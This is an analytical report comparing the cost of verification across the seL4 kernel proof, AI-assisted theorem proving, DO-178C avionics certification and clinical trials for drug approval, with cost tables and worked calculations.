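The cost of verifying seL4 is usually compared with the cost of certification under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, whose levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. Published figures for certification differ by a factor of ten. In 2009 Klein and colleagues gave an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line for EAL6, or $87 million for a kernel the size of seL4. Trustworthy Systems gives $1,000 a line, or $8.7 million, and Klein elsewhere also gives $1,000, citing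 a 2004 conference paper, but neither source mentions the higher figure.

The lower figure is almost certainly the right one. At $240,000 per person-year, $87 million would pay for about 360 person-years of work on a kernel that took 2.2 person-years to write. An extra zero in the cost per line would explain both of the 2009 numbers. Heiser also recalls that Green Hills, which makes a rival high-assurance kernel, put that kernel's full cost, from design through certification, at about $1,000 a line. All three figures could go back to Green Hills's experience, though, since it sold a kernel with an EAL6+ certificate and its estimate dates from about the same time as the 2004 paper.

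At $1,000 a line, EAL6 cost about two and a half times as much as seL4, excluding the cost of the tools. The misprinted figure would make it 25 times as much. With all 25 person-years of verification and the building work included, seL4 cost about $760 a line, about a quarter less than EAL6.

The two sums also pay for different things. According to the seL4 project's website, the Common Criteria require formal methods only at EAL6 and above. Even EAL7 requires formal proof only down to the design, with an informal mapping from the design to the code. But the standard also covers testing, vulnerability assessment and support over the product's life, which a proof does not replace. Klein admits that the comparison is not entirely fair for this reason, and because the standard mostly concerns security properties rather than full correctness. He argues that verification is still the most expensive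 part of certification.

### The cost of changing the kernel

A proof applies to one version of the code. The team changed the kernel several times during the project and recorded some of the costs of re-proving it.

| Change | Building | Re-proving |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation that users cannot observe | not reported | low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| New system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | under 1 person-week |
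| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | not reported | about 1 person-year |

Adding reply capabilities to seL4 changed less than 5% of the code, but the proof work took about 17% as much effort as the original proof. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under tight restrictions, and many invariants depended on those restrictions. Reply capabilities, however, are created during communication between threads and deleted after one use. The team had to prove complicated preconditions for many new paths through the code. Some of these preconditions turned out to be false, so the team had to change existing invariants and prove the new versions for the whole kernel.

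One person-year is 17% of about 6 person-years, not of 11 or 20. The 17% seems to be a share of the proof work done before this change, which the team made after finishing the first version of the design proof. The change took about 9% of the final 11 person-years. Both percentages are out of proportion to the amount of code.

Re-proving the kernel after its largest change took several times as much work as building the change. If "several person-months" means three to six, the burden (proof work divided by building work) was between 3 and 8. The original kernel's burden was 5, so a long series of such changes would not lower the lifetime burden. Optimisations would lower it, and the code that the proof covers has no implementation bugs to fix, which saves work that an ordinary project has to do. Even so, the proof has grown from 200,000 lines in 2009 to more than 600,000 as the team added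 security properties, features and new hardware.

### Why larger systems cost more per line

Heiser remarks that proof effort grows roughly with the square of code size. If proving *n* lines of code takes effort *V* = *kn*² and building them takes *D* = *mn*, where *k* and *m* are constants, then the burden, *V*/*D* = (*k*/*m*)*n*, grows in proportion to code size.

The evidence for quadratic growth comes from studies of seL4's proofs, which Klein and colleagues summarise in their later review. The studies found that the specification of each kernel operation grows in proportion to its C code, and that effort grows in proportion to lines of proof. But the length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved, measured by the number of distinct definitions it involves. Together these results suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification's size.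 Klein and colleagues avoid calling this a predictive model. The coefficients varied widely between projects, and a wider study of about 200 Isabelle developments found that the pattern held well in only about 50, with software proofs among the best fits.

Taken literally, the rule means that a kernel ten times the size of seL4 would need 100 times the proof effort, or 1,100 person-years. But if engineers could build it as ten independent parts, each the size of seL4, the proofs would take 110 person-years and the burden would stay at 5. Klein expects application code to be easier to divide into independent parts than a microkernel, whose parts depend heavily on one another.

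Engineers can also reduce the work by proving less of a system. Klein describes a device that connects a terminal to either of two secret networks and must never let information pass between them. It contains Linux systems of about a million lines each, but the kernel confines them, so the security argument depends only on the kernel and a program of about 2,000 lines. Proving that the design keeps the networks apart took three to four weeks. At the time, the team had not yet proved that the small program's code matched the design, or several other links in the argument, so this demonstrated the method but was not a finished product.

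### What AI has made cheaper

Writing proofs is a good job for an unreliable assistant because a proof checker rejects any wrong step. AI systems have improved at it very quickly. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system built around Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Aria gives the agent one lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one) and lets it write the whole proof as it sees fit. A program then checks the proof with Coq, a proof checker similar to Isabelle. If Coq rejects the proof, the agent receives the failing line, the error and what remains to be proved, and may retry up to 30 times.

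Kan and colleagues tested Aria on Iris, a library for proving facts about concurrent programs, which are among the hardest to verify. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core parts of Iris, 79% at the first attempt and none with more than 28 retries. The run took about 380 hours of model time, a little over five minutes per lemma on average, and the hardest lemma took 4.7 hours. Kan and colleagues used a subscription instead of paying per token, and give no total in tokens or dollars.

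They left every lemma's statement in place and removed only its proof. Choosing the statements is a large part of the work, because a good sequence of lemmas breaks a hard theorem into easy steps. Their results suggest how much this matters. Aria also proved 72 lemmas from an unfinished version of Iris for Lean, another proof checker. These state roughly the same mathematics as the 49 corresponding Coq lemmas, but in smaller pieces. Aria's first-attempt success rate was 90% on the Lean lemmas and 76% on the Coq ones, and its average time was 97 seconds on the Lean lemmas and 149 on the Coq ones.

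The model may have seen the published Iris proofs in training. This is less of a concern for the Lean lemmas, which had no existing Lean proofs to memorise, though their Coq counterparts were public. Kan and colleagues also report that Aria's proofs differ from the published ones, apart from those of trivial one-line lemmas.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model that proved 52% of 660 seL4 theorems. The previous best was 27%, on a different selection. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 77.6%. In its system, a small model trained on other seL4 proofs suggests next proof steps, and the system runs each one in Isabelle. It discards any that lead to a statement with a counterexample and continues from the most promising. If the search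 fails, it calls Isabelle's automatic prover.

The 77.6% overstates the saving in labour, because the system did best on short proofs. The theorems it proved account for 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs, and it succeeded on only about 20% of theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines. If effort is proportional to lines of proof, as the seL4 studies found, removing 36.2% of the 11 person-years leaves about 7 person-years. The burden would fall from 5 to about 3.2, assuming the same building effort and ignoring the cost of computing.

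He and colleagues also report that the system saves 79.8% of expert effort when people and AI work together. They estimated this with a simulation that gave the system the opening lines of the human proof and had it try to finish. Theorems that the system proved with no help account for 77.6 of the 79.8 points, so the simulation adds only about two points to the headline success rate. It also has the same bias towards short proofs, because every theorem counts equally however long its proof.

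The same study gives one of the few dollar figures, about $4.10 per theorem to search for a proof with commercial models from OpenAI or DeepSeek. At that price, one attempt at each of the 29,125 seL4 theorems in the dataset would cost about $120,000, or half a person-year at Klein's rate. But a DeepSeek version with every aid the team tried proved only 52% of a sample of 200 theorems, and people or a better system would still have to prove the ones it missed.

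None of these systems had to find the specification or the invariants. Kan and colleagues name writing specifications as the next step. For seL4 the abstract specification took only about four person-months, so how much effort AI could save depends on the invariants. They took about 6.4 of the 11 person-years, which includes both working out what the invariants should be and proving that every operation preserves them. The theorems that He and colleagues used include many of these preservation proofs, so AI already does some of that work.

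The 2009 accounts do not separate the effort of finding invariants from the effort of proving them. Suppose that a fraction *f* of this effort went into finding them, and that AI did all the other proof work at no cost. The remaining burden would be 6.4*f*/2.2, or about 2.9*f*. If finding invariants took a quarter of the effort, the burden would be about 0.7, and if it took all of it, about 2.9. Even then the burden might be lower, because people often discover that an invariant is wrong by trying to prove it, as the team did with reply capabilities. Cheap, fast proof attempts would expose such mistakes sooner.

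*The Prover Is the Judge*, the study of AI-written security software, comes closer to testing the whole job because its agents wrote new programs as well as proofs. They worked in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof, and the study reports that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less. Calculating a burden would also require the cost of the agents' computing and of writing the same programs without proof. Some defects also got through the proofs, including the faulty encoder.

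## The cost of certifying avionics software under DO-178C

Companies that write aircraft software must verify it before regulators will approve the aircraft, whereas the seL4 team chose to prove its kernel correct. That team recorded its effort, but most published cost figures for avionics verification come from consultants, vendors and surveys rather than company accounts, and they conflict. A NASA researcher puts verification and validation at 75% of the cost of developing the software, while a consultant who trains companies in DO-178C says the standard adds 25–40% to costs.

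DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, is a standard from RTCA, a US aviation standards body. Its first version appeared in 1982. According to *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a guide from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, the 1992 version (DO-178B) replaced a prescribed process with objectives and gave companies more freedom in how to meet them. DO-178C followed in 2012 and kept most of the core text. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepts it as a way to show that software is safe enough to fly, and EASA, the European regulator, accepts the equivalent ED-12C.

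The FAA's *AC 20-171*, a circular on alternatives to DO-178B, describes that standard as "a means, but not the only means" of gaining approval. Anyone who proposes an alternative has to show that it gives the same level of assurance.

### Software levels

A company first works out the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft, which sets the software level. Level A is for catastrophic failures, which could kill many people and destroy the aircraft, according to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*. Level B is for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for failures with no effect on safety.

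The level determines how many objectives the company must meet. An objective is a result the company must show evidence for, such as tests that run every statement in the code. There are 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B and 62 at C. Level D has fewer than half as many as C, and level E has none. At level A, 43 of the objectives concern verification, and the rest concern planning, development, version control, quality assurance and dealings with the regulator.

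The number of objectives is a poor guide to cost because some take far more work than others. Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but one of them is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the strictest test rule in the standard. Level C requires tests that run every statement, and level B adds tests that take every branch in the code both ways.

### Independence, traceability and delegated approval

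Some objectives require independence, which means that someone other than the person who produced the work must verify it. The two can work for the same company. Traceability means linking each requirement to the design, code and tests that implement and check it, so that engineers can find untested requirements and see what a change affects.

The best evidence on what companies think of these rules is a survey that the FAA commissioned in the late 1990s. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey et al., 1999) reports the answers of engineers and managers who had worked with DO-178B. More than 70 companies registered 416 people, of whom 300 replied, and 292 replies were complete enough to use. The sample was not random, because nobody had a list of everyone in the field, and respondents rated costs in words such as "small" or "substantial", not in hours or dollars.

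US regulations also let the FAA appoint Designated Engineering Representatives (DERs), engineers who examine a company's evidence and approve it on the FAA's behalf. In 1999 DERs approved most of the data for airborne products in the United States. Of the 56 DERs the survey reached, over 93% were company DERs rather than outside consultants. Companies therefore paid for part of the regulator's work, and the cost of certification should include that expense even though it isn't in the FAA's budget.

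Among the 177 respondents who had worked with a software DER on airborne systems, more than 80% were satisfied. About 70% thought the FAA delegated the right amount, 25% wanted it to delegate more and 5% wanted it to delegate less. But the respondents were people whose work DERs check, along with some DERs, so their satisfaction does not show that the checks were strict. Of 58 respondents who had worked on a project where several DERs had overlapping duties, 41% blamed disagreements among the DERs for delays and wasted resources.

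### A worked example of MC/DC

Suppose a program should act when (A and B) or C is true. A, B and C are conditions, each either true or false, and the whole expression is a decision. MC/DC requires tests in which the decision and every condition take both values, and which show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Testing four of the eight possible combinations of A, B and C is enough to meet this requirement.

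| Test | A | B | C | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different results, so A affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C. C can change the result only when A or B is false, so at least one of them must be false in tests 3 and 4.

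An expression with *n* independent conditions, each appearing once, needs *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Ten conditions need 11 tests instead of 1,024.

MC/DC catches mistakes that weaker rules miss. Suppose a programmer types "or" for "and", so the code computes A or B or C. The level B rule requires one test where the decision is true and one where it is false. An engineer could meet that rule with test 1 and a test where all three conditions are false, and the faulty code would pass both. MC/DC also requires showing that A alone can change the result of the code as written, which here takes a test with A true and B and C false. The code returns true on that test where the requirement calls for false, so the engineer finds the mistake.

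If the programmer had left B out, MC/DC would not require a test of it, because coverage measures only the code that exists. Developers therefore usually write tests from the requirements first, then use coverage to see what those tests missed. In the survey, 59% of respondents with level A experience worked this way, while 32.5% did coverage testing separately.

No one in the survey gave a figure for the cost of MC/DC, but 67.5% of those with level A experience called it substantial and another 7% called it nearly prohibitive. Several said tools had reduced the cost. Respondents disagreed about the value of MC/DC. Twelve per cent had never found an error with it and 59% rarely had, but 21 of the 116 people who had found errors said that some were safety-critical. One respondent said the errors were rare but the hardest to find.

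### What companies would do without the rules

Hayhurst and colleagues also asked how much effort companies would spend on each activity if DO-178B did not require it. The answers help in estimating the surcharge, which excludes work that companies would do anyway.

| Requirement | Cost substantial or worse | Would spend the same or almost as much without the rule | Somewhat or extremely valuable |
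|---|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | 32% | 73% | 57–79%, depending on the objective |
| Traceability | 55% | 66% | 87% |
| Independence | 48% | 59% | 82% |
| Tool qualification (showing that a software tool can be trusted) | 40% | under 37% | not reported |
| MC/DC | 75% | 24% | 48% |

Most companies would have kept most of their traceability and quality assurance, so these activities can take up a large share of the budget but add little to the surcharge. By contrast, 71% of respondents said their companies would spend substantially less on MC/DC, or nothing. These answers are guesses about a hypothetical, and engineers may not like to admit that their companies would cut corners. If that biased their answers, the true surcharge is higher than the table shows.

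### The published cost figures

Guillaume Brat of NASA's Ames Research Center writes in *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems* that verification and validation "drives 75%" of the cost of developing software for commercial transport aircraft, mostly because DO-178B relies heavily on testing. He gives no source for the figure. "Drives" is also ambiguous, so the 75% may include the cost of rewriting code and redesigning parts of the system, which he says late testing forces companies to do. By his figures, 80–90% of faults arise before testing starts, and testing catches 96% of them.

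The 25–40% figure comes from Vance Hilderman, co-founder of AFuzion, which sells DO-178C training and consulting. His *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* puts the increase in initial software engineering costs at 20–40% for DO-178B and 25–40% for DO-178C. He bases his comparisons on dozens of reviews of companies' processes, but does not publish the data. His baseline for the individual levels is "medium-quality" software, such as good financial or consumer products, written by companies with fairly disciplined processes.

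Hilderman's figures for individual levels do not fit his overall range of 25–40%. He puts level D at 15% above the baseline and says level C takes 35% more effort than D, which makes level C about 55% more expensive than the baseline. Solcept, a consultancy that has compared several cost models, cites the same paper for a further 10% increase from C to B, which brings level B to about 71%. On Hilderman's own numbers, the range is therefore too low for levels A to C, unless he means an average that includes a lot of level D software.

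Real-Time Innovations, which sells communication software with a package of level A certification evidence, gives a figure of about $100 per line of code. Avionics' *DO-178C*, a trade-magazine article from around 2017, reports it as the order of magnitude "in some cases". In the article, the figure covers writing the software as well as producing the certification evidence, though people sometimes take it as the price of the evidence alone. Neither the vendor nor the magazine gives data for it.

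The last figures are for lines of code per day. Koopman (2018), in *Cost of highly safety critical software*, reproduces them from a study of flight-critical radio equipment published by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Solcept lists what appears to be the same study under the name of Rockwell Collins, a large avionics manufacturer. The study labels these rates "industry experience", and Koopman notes that it also contains less pessimistic cost models. In his own experience, good teams can write solid software that is not life-critical at up to 16 lines a day.

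| Figure | Who states it | What it covers | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of software cost | Brat, NASA | Verification and validation, perhaps with rework | None |
| 20–40% extra (DO-178B), 25–40% extra (DO-178C) | Hilderman, consultant | Extra cost of a first product | Consulting experience, no published data |
| About $100 a line, in some cases | Real-Time Innovations, vendor | Writing the software and compiling the evidence | None |
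| 3–12 lines a day at level A, 25–64 at level D | Study published by Eurocontrol, reproduced by Koopman | Apparently all work on the software | "Industry experience" |

The table below converts the study's rates, in lines per day, into costs per line. It uses the $240,000 per person-year that Klein's seL4 figures imply, or about $1,090 a day assuming 220 working days a year, and assumes that the study's rates include everyone's time, including testers'. The last two columns show effort per line relative to level D, first from the study's rates and then from Hilderman's steps, with Solcept's 10% for level B.

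| Level | Lines a day | Cost per line | Effort relative to level D (study) | Effort relative to level D (Hilderman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | $91–364 | 5.3–8.3 | slightly above 1.5 |
| B | 8–20 | $55–136 | 3.1–3.2 | 1.5 |
| C | 15–40 | $27–73 | 1.6–1.7 | 1.35 |
| D | 25–64 | $17–44 | 1 | 1 |

The figure of $100 a line fits level B or the cheaper end of level A. Excluding its reusable tools, seL4 cost about $370 a line, roughly the same as the most expensive level A software here. These comparisons are approximate because the wages and dollars come from different years.

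The two sources disagree most about the top levels. Hilderman argues that going from level B to level A adds little cost. He says the extra reliability at level A must come mainly from redundant hardware. He also says that tests written from detailed requirements for level B already cover 80–90% or more of the branches. In the study, each line of code costs 1.7 to 2.7 times as much at level A as at level B. Solcept thinks the study's cost increases between levels are probably too high. The 1999 survey is closer to the study, since three-quarters of respondents with level A experience called the cost of MC/DC alone substantial or worse, though tools have improved since then.

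### Can 75% and 25–40% both be right?

If the standard adds only verification, rearranging the earlier formula gives the verification share of an ordinary product, *s*₀, from the certified product's share *s* and the surcharge *c*:

*s*₀ = *s*(1 + *c*) − *c*.

With *s* = 75% and *c* = 25%, *s*₀ is 0.9375 − 0.25, or about 69%. With *c* = 40%, it is 1.05 − 0.40, or 65%. So the two figures agree only if an ordinary commercial project spends at least 65% of its budget on verification, or nearly two dollars for every dollar of building. That seems high, though it is possible if verification includes all debugging and rework. To reach a share of 75%, the surcharge would have to be 100% if an ordinary project spent 50% on verification, and 180% if it spent 30%.

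If verification makes up 30% of the cost of level D software and all the extra effort at higher levels, the daily rates imply that its share is about 57% at level C, 78% at level B and around 90% at level A. These are probably overestimates, since some of the extra effort goes into writing more detailed requirements. They suggest that 75% is plausible for levels A and B but too high for C and D.

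The 25–40% is more doubtful as a general figure. It is lower than its author's own numbers for individual levels, it conflicts with the daily rates, and it comes from someone whose business depends on companies finding the standard affordable. It may still hold for a well-run company moving to level D or a modest level C project. The surcharge also depends heavily on the baseline. Solcept quotes another Hilderman estimate that starts from "basic development" and adds requirements, design, testing and safety work before it reaches certification. Multiplying its steps makes level B cost 5.7 times as much as basic development, a surcharge of 470%.

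Brat's 75% figure is not backed by evidence, so it is better treated as an informed opinion about critical software than a measurement. The true share is probably lower for avionics as a whole, which includes much level C and D software.

### Costs from the approval process

Some of the cost comes from how the FAA applies the standard rather than from how much verification the standard demands. In 1999, FAA offices in different regions often interpreted DO-178B differently. Hayhurst and colleagues found that 39 of the 52 respondents who had dealt with more than one office had received inconsistent guidance within three years, and 61% of those 39 reported major additional costs. Of the 77 respondents who knew their main office well enough to rate it, half said the FAA had broken a verbal agreement and 20% said it had broken a written one. The most common explanation was a change in FAA staff.

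Paperwork added to the cost of certification. Fifty-five per cent of survey respondents had updated documents near the end of a project in ways that had no effect on safety or maintenance, and in 61% of these cases the updates delayed approval. Forty per cent said they produced at least some documents only for certification. However, Hayhurst and colleagues found that many of the more detailed complaints came from misunderstandings of the rules. Seventy per cent of respondents were satisfied with the approval process or neutral about it.

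The survey also found that 28 per cent of respondents had worked on a system that complied with DO-178B but still had a software-related error serious enough for a service bulletin or an airworthiness directive (a mandatory order to fix aircraft). They listed 146 causes, of which 69 were mistakes in the requirements, 35 in the code and 32 in the design. Mistakes in the requirements, the largest group, are failures of validation, and testing the code against its requirements cannot catch them.

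Changes to finished software also cost money. Rebecca Morrison, a programme director at RTCA, told Avionics that re-testing all the software is one of the biggest costs. Companies can limit re-testing by showing that one part can change without affecting the others, for instance by keeping configuration files separate from the core program. According to Hilderman, DO-178C raised costs for companies that had written only sketchy low-level requirements under DO-178B, because they had to write and test much more detailed ones. Cyrille Comar, who helped to define DO-178C, told the magazine that new programmes can no longer use DO-178B. But EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* includes guidance on using existing DO-178B processes for new software, so the restriction may be looser than he suggests.

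### The FAA's study of alternatives

The FAA later paid for a three-phase study of whether another approach could provide the same safety for less money. In *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations*, Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues (2016) compared DO-178B with standards from other safety-critical industries, including space and medical systems, and found nothing better. They judged avionics software relatively free of errors but "quite expensive", and saw no reason for radical change.

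They proposed improving the work within the standard, mostly by finding mistakes in requirements earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. One proposal was to use Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis that identifies how commands between parts of a system could be unsafe even if every part works as specified. On a flight guidance system, it found three times as many safety issues in the requirements as fault tree analysis, the traditional method of working backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Leveson invented the technique, so an independent comparison would carry more weight. The team wanted to try it next on a real project with an aviation company.

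Another proposal was model-based development, in which engineers write requirements and designs as precise models that a computer can check before anyone writes code. Rockwell Collins reported significant savings from removing nearly all faults before testing began. When requirements changed late, its engineers updated the models and reran the checks, whereas a conventional project might have had to revise thousands of tests.

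The study also recommended formal verification, the approach seL4's team took. Airbus and Dassault Aviation had replaced some testing of individual program units with proofs, and found that this cut maintenance costs significantly. Their experience is more encouraging than seL4's, where re-proving the kernel after a large change took several times as much work as making the change, probably because a proof about one small unit does not depend on invariants that run through the whole system. Replacing tests with proofs is easier under DO-178C than it was under DO-178B, because a supplement, DO-333, sets out how a company can get credit for proofs.

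Heimdahl and colleagues also warned that engineers can misuse assumptions in a proof and get a misleading result. They added that when tools replace people, a company may miss mistakes that skilled engineers would have noticed while doing something else. No one had measured this effect.

### Software that learns

DO-178C assumes that engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement. This doesn't hold for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on numbers set by training, and no single number implements a requirement. Coverage rules also become much less informative. The code that runs a simple network is mostly a loop that multiplies matrices, so a handful of tests could run every statement and take every branch without showing whether the network behaves well.

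In one of Brat's examples, a prototype NASA controller for an F-15 fighter used a neural network to learn how the aircraft flew after damage. Brat's team checked the controller for reads and writes outside the program's allotted memory using IKOS, a NASA tool that looks for errors in code without running it. IKOS proved 254 of 292 memory operations safe, found that 18 could never run and gave warnings about the other 20. Brat blames the warnings on the way the code stores the network as a matrix. Even without any warnings, the check would have shown only that the program used its memory correctly, not whether the controller had learned to fly the damaged aircraft.

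## The cost of clinical trials in drug development

Like a neural network, a drug is hard to check against written requirements, because nobody can predict everything a molecule will do in the human body from its structure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which some writers propose as a model for regulating AI, therefore requires companies to test new drugs in people. By most estimates, these clinical trials account for 50% to 70% of the cost of developing a drug.

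### What each phase tests

A company first studies a drug in the laboratory and in animals, which is called the nonclinical stage. It then tests the drug in people, in three phases before approval. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to learn which doses people tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to patients with the disease, look for signs that it works and choose a dose. In phase 3, they test that dose on a larger group to confirm the benefit and find less common harms. Further trials after approval make up phase 4. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, put average enrolment at 51 people per trial in phase 1, 235 in phase 2 and 630 in phase 3.

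In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a comparator, either a placebo (a dummy treatment) or an existing drug. The groups then differ only by treatment and by chance, so if their outcomes differ by more than chance can explain, that is evidence that the drug caused the difference. The FDA bases its approval decision mainly on a few pivotal trials, usually in phase 3.

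Phases 1 and 2 are partly design work, since they settle the dose and often the disease the drug will treat. Only phase 3 is much like testing a finished product.

### The 1962 law

Before 1962, US law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. In the late 1950s the West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the FDA, kept asking for better evidence of safety.

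Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required proof of efficacy as well as safety. Thalidomide had failed on safety, so the efficacy requirement did not follow directly from the disaster. Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent years investigating drug prices and exaggerated claims, and the scandal won his bill the support it had lacked. *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Moore, Zhang and Anderson, 2018) reports that the standard since then has been two or more adequate and well-controlled trials, so that one result can confirm another.

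The law requires evidence that a drug works, but not an explanation of how it works. In 1998, for example, the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep pregnant women from taking it. Researchers did not identify the main protein behind its effects until 2010.

A trial is therefore closer to a test of an AI model's outputs than to an interpretability audit. It has the same weakness as output testing, because it covers only the kinds of patients, doses and lengths of treatment that the researchers tried. Without a known mechanism, it is hard to predict a drug's effects outside that range.

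### Estimates of what a drug costs

Published estimates run from under $200 million to well over $2 billion per drug, largely because they include different costs. The direct cost is the cash a company spends on one successful drug. The expected cost adds the money spent on candidates that failed. The capitalised cost also adds the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited.

Sertkaya and colleagues multiplied the cost per patient by the number of patients and trials. They took the cost per patient from databases covering thousands of trial contracts from 2000 to 2018. Their mean direct cost is $172.7 million per drug, which rises to $515.8 million with the cost of failed drugs included and $879.3 million with the cost of capital added.

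In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) worked from the top down, comparing the research spending of 268 listed companies with the number of patient-months in their trials (one patient in a trial for one month). Each extra patient-month was associated with about $6,500 in extra spending. They then counted the patient-months behind 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019 to estimate what each cost. The median capitalised cost was $708 million and the mean $1.31 billion, though excluding two expensive drugs cut the mean to $950 million. The median better reflects the cost of a typical drug, but a company paying for its whole portfolio needs the mean.

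Some listed US companies also report spending on individual drugs in the accounts they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers found usable figures for 63 of the 355 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. The median capitalised cost was $985 million and the mean $1.34 billion. Smaller companies are probably over-represented, since large ones often report only a total for all their drugs.

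The highest well-known estimate of drug development costs comes from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development (CSDD) in the US. In *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) estimated spending of $1,395 million per approved drug, counting failures, or $2,558 million with the cost of capital added. Tufts CSDD (2019) calls the $1,163 million difference time costs, meaning the returns that investors forgo during development. Outsiders cannot check the data, which ten companies supplied on 106 drugs. In *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs*, Love (2016) describes the three researchers as industry consultants.

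Sertkaya and colleagues put the direct cost of the clinical phases at $117.4 million per drug, about a third of the $339.3 million in the Tufts data. The secrecy of the Tufts data does not prove that its figure is wrong, and Sertkaya and colleagues may have underestimated the cost, because their data lack some early-phase and non-US trials. But the Tufts sample probably overrepresents large companies that run expensive programmes, which would raise its estimate.

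### The share that goes to trials

| Estimate | Direct cost | Cost with failures and capital | Share spent on clinical phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertkaya and colleagues, trial contracts | mean $173 million | mean $879 million | 68% of direct cost, 60.5% with failures, 53% with failures and capital |
| Mulcahy and colleagues, company totals | median $150 million, mean $369 million | median $708 million, mean $1.31 billion | cannot be separated |
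| Company filings on 63 drugs | median $319 million, mean $374 million | median $985 million, mean $1.34 billion | up to about 88% with failures and capital (median of 19 drugs) |
| DiMasi and colleagues, confidential survey | $339 million for clinical phases only | mean $2.56 billion | about 69% with failures, about 57% with failures and capital |

Mulcahy and colleagues give no clinical share because they spread all of a company's research spending, including laboratory work, over its patient-months. The 88% clinical share from company filings is what remains after subtracting nonclinical spending. It is probably too high because many companies do not assign early laboratory work to a particular drug, so the cost of that work is missing from the drug's accounts.

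The clinical shares from Sertkaya and colleagues and from Tufts agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Sertkaya and colleagues had little data on nonclinical spending, so they used the Tufts ratio, which puts it at 44.6% of clinical spending. With failures included, that ratio makes trials 1/1.446, or 69%, of combined nonclinical and clinical spending. *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021) found that the few studies with a breakdown put the clinical share at 50–58%.

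The estimate depends as much on what counts as verification as on the data. The 68% share leaves out FDA review and phase 4, which also check the drug. Adding them raises verification to 93% of direct cost, a burden of nearly 14, and some of the remaining 7% pays for safety tests in animals. Counting only phase 3 gives 52%, a burden of about 1.1. The 68% share is probably the best single figure to compare with seL4 or avionics because, like their figures, it excludes failures.

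### Why failures and capital multiply the cost

Failures cost far more in drug development than in software because a company usually cannot repair a molecule that turns out to be toxic or ineffective. It abandons the drug and loses the money already spent, whereas engineers can usually fix a bug they find during verification.

To include them, Sertkaya and colleagues divide the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering it will reach the market. They then compound this cost up to the date of approval at 11% a year, a return that investors might have earned elsewhere at similar risk. If a stage starts *a* years before approval and ends *b* years before it, and spending is even throughout, the cost grows by a factor of

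*g* = (e^(*ra*) − e^(*rb*)) / (*r*(*a* − *b*)), with *r* = 0.11.

Failures triple the direct cost and the cost of capital adds another 70%, for a combined factor of about five. The study reports an expected cost of $515.8 million, but its inputs give about $495 million. Nearly all the difference is in the FDA review stage, to which the study assigns about $24 million, although dividing $2.6 million by the 88.3% approval rate gives only about $3 million.

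Newer success rates make the multiple larger. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that in 2014–2023, 47% of drug programmes passed phase 1, 28% passed phase 2, 55% passed phase 3 and 92% of those filed for approval obtained it. Multiplying these rates gives a 6.7% chance that a drug entering phase 1 reaches the market. The table combines the rates with the direct costs and timings from Sertkaya and colleagues, and keeps their estimate that 68% of candidates pass the nonclinical stage.

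| Stage | Direct cost per candidate | Candidates per approved drug | Cost with failures | Growth factor *g* | Cost with failures and capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical | $11.8 million | 22.1 | $261 million | 2.54 | $663 million |
| Phase 1 | $7.1 million | 15.0 | $107 million | 1.94 | $207 million |
| Phase 2 | $21.0 million | 7.1 | $148 million | 1.62 | $240 million |
| Phase 3 | $89.3 million | 2.0 | $176 million | 1.24 | $219 million |
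| FDA review | $2.6 million | 1.1 | $3 million | 1.08 | $3 million |
| Phase 4 | $40.9 million | 1.0 | $41 million | 0.85 | $35 million |
| Total | $172.7 million | | $736 million | | $1,367 million |

The total cost is almost eight times the direct cost. The nonclinical share grows most, from 7% of the direct cost to nearly half of the total, because that stage has the most failures and the longest wait before approval. Including failures and the cost of capital therefore raises the cost of a drug but lowers the share spent on trials. If nonclinical spending matched the Tufts ratio instead of being $11.8 million per candidate, the total would be about seven times the direct cost.

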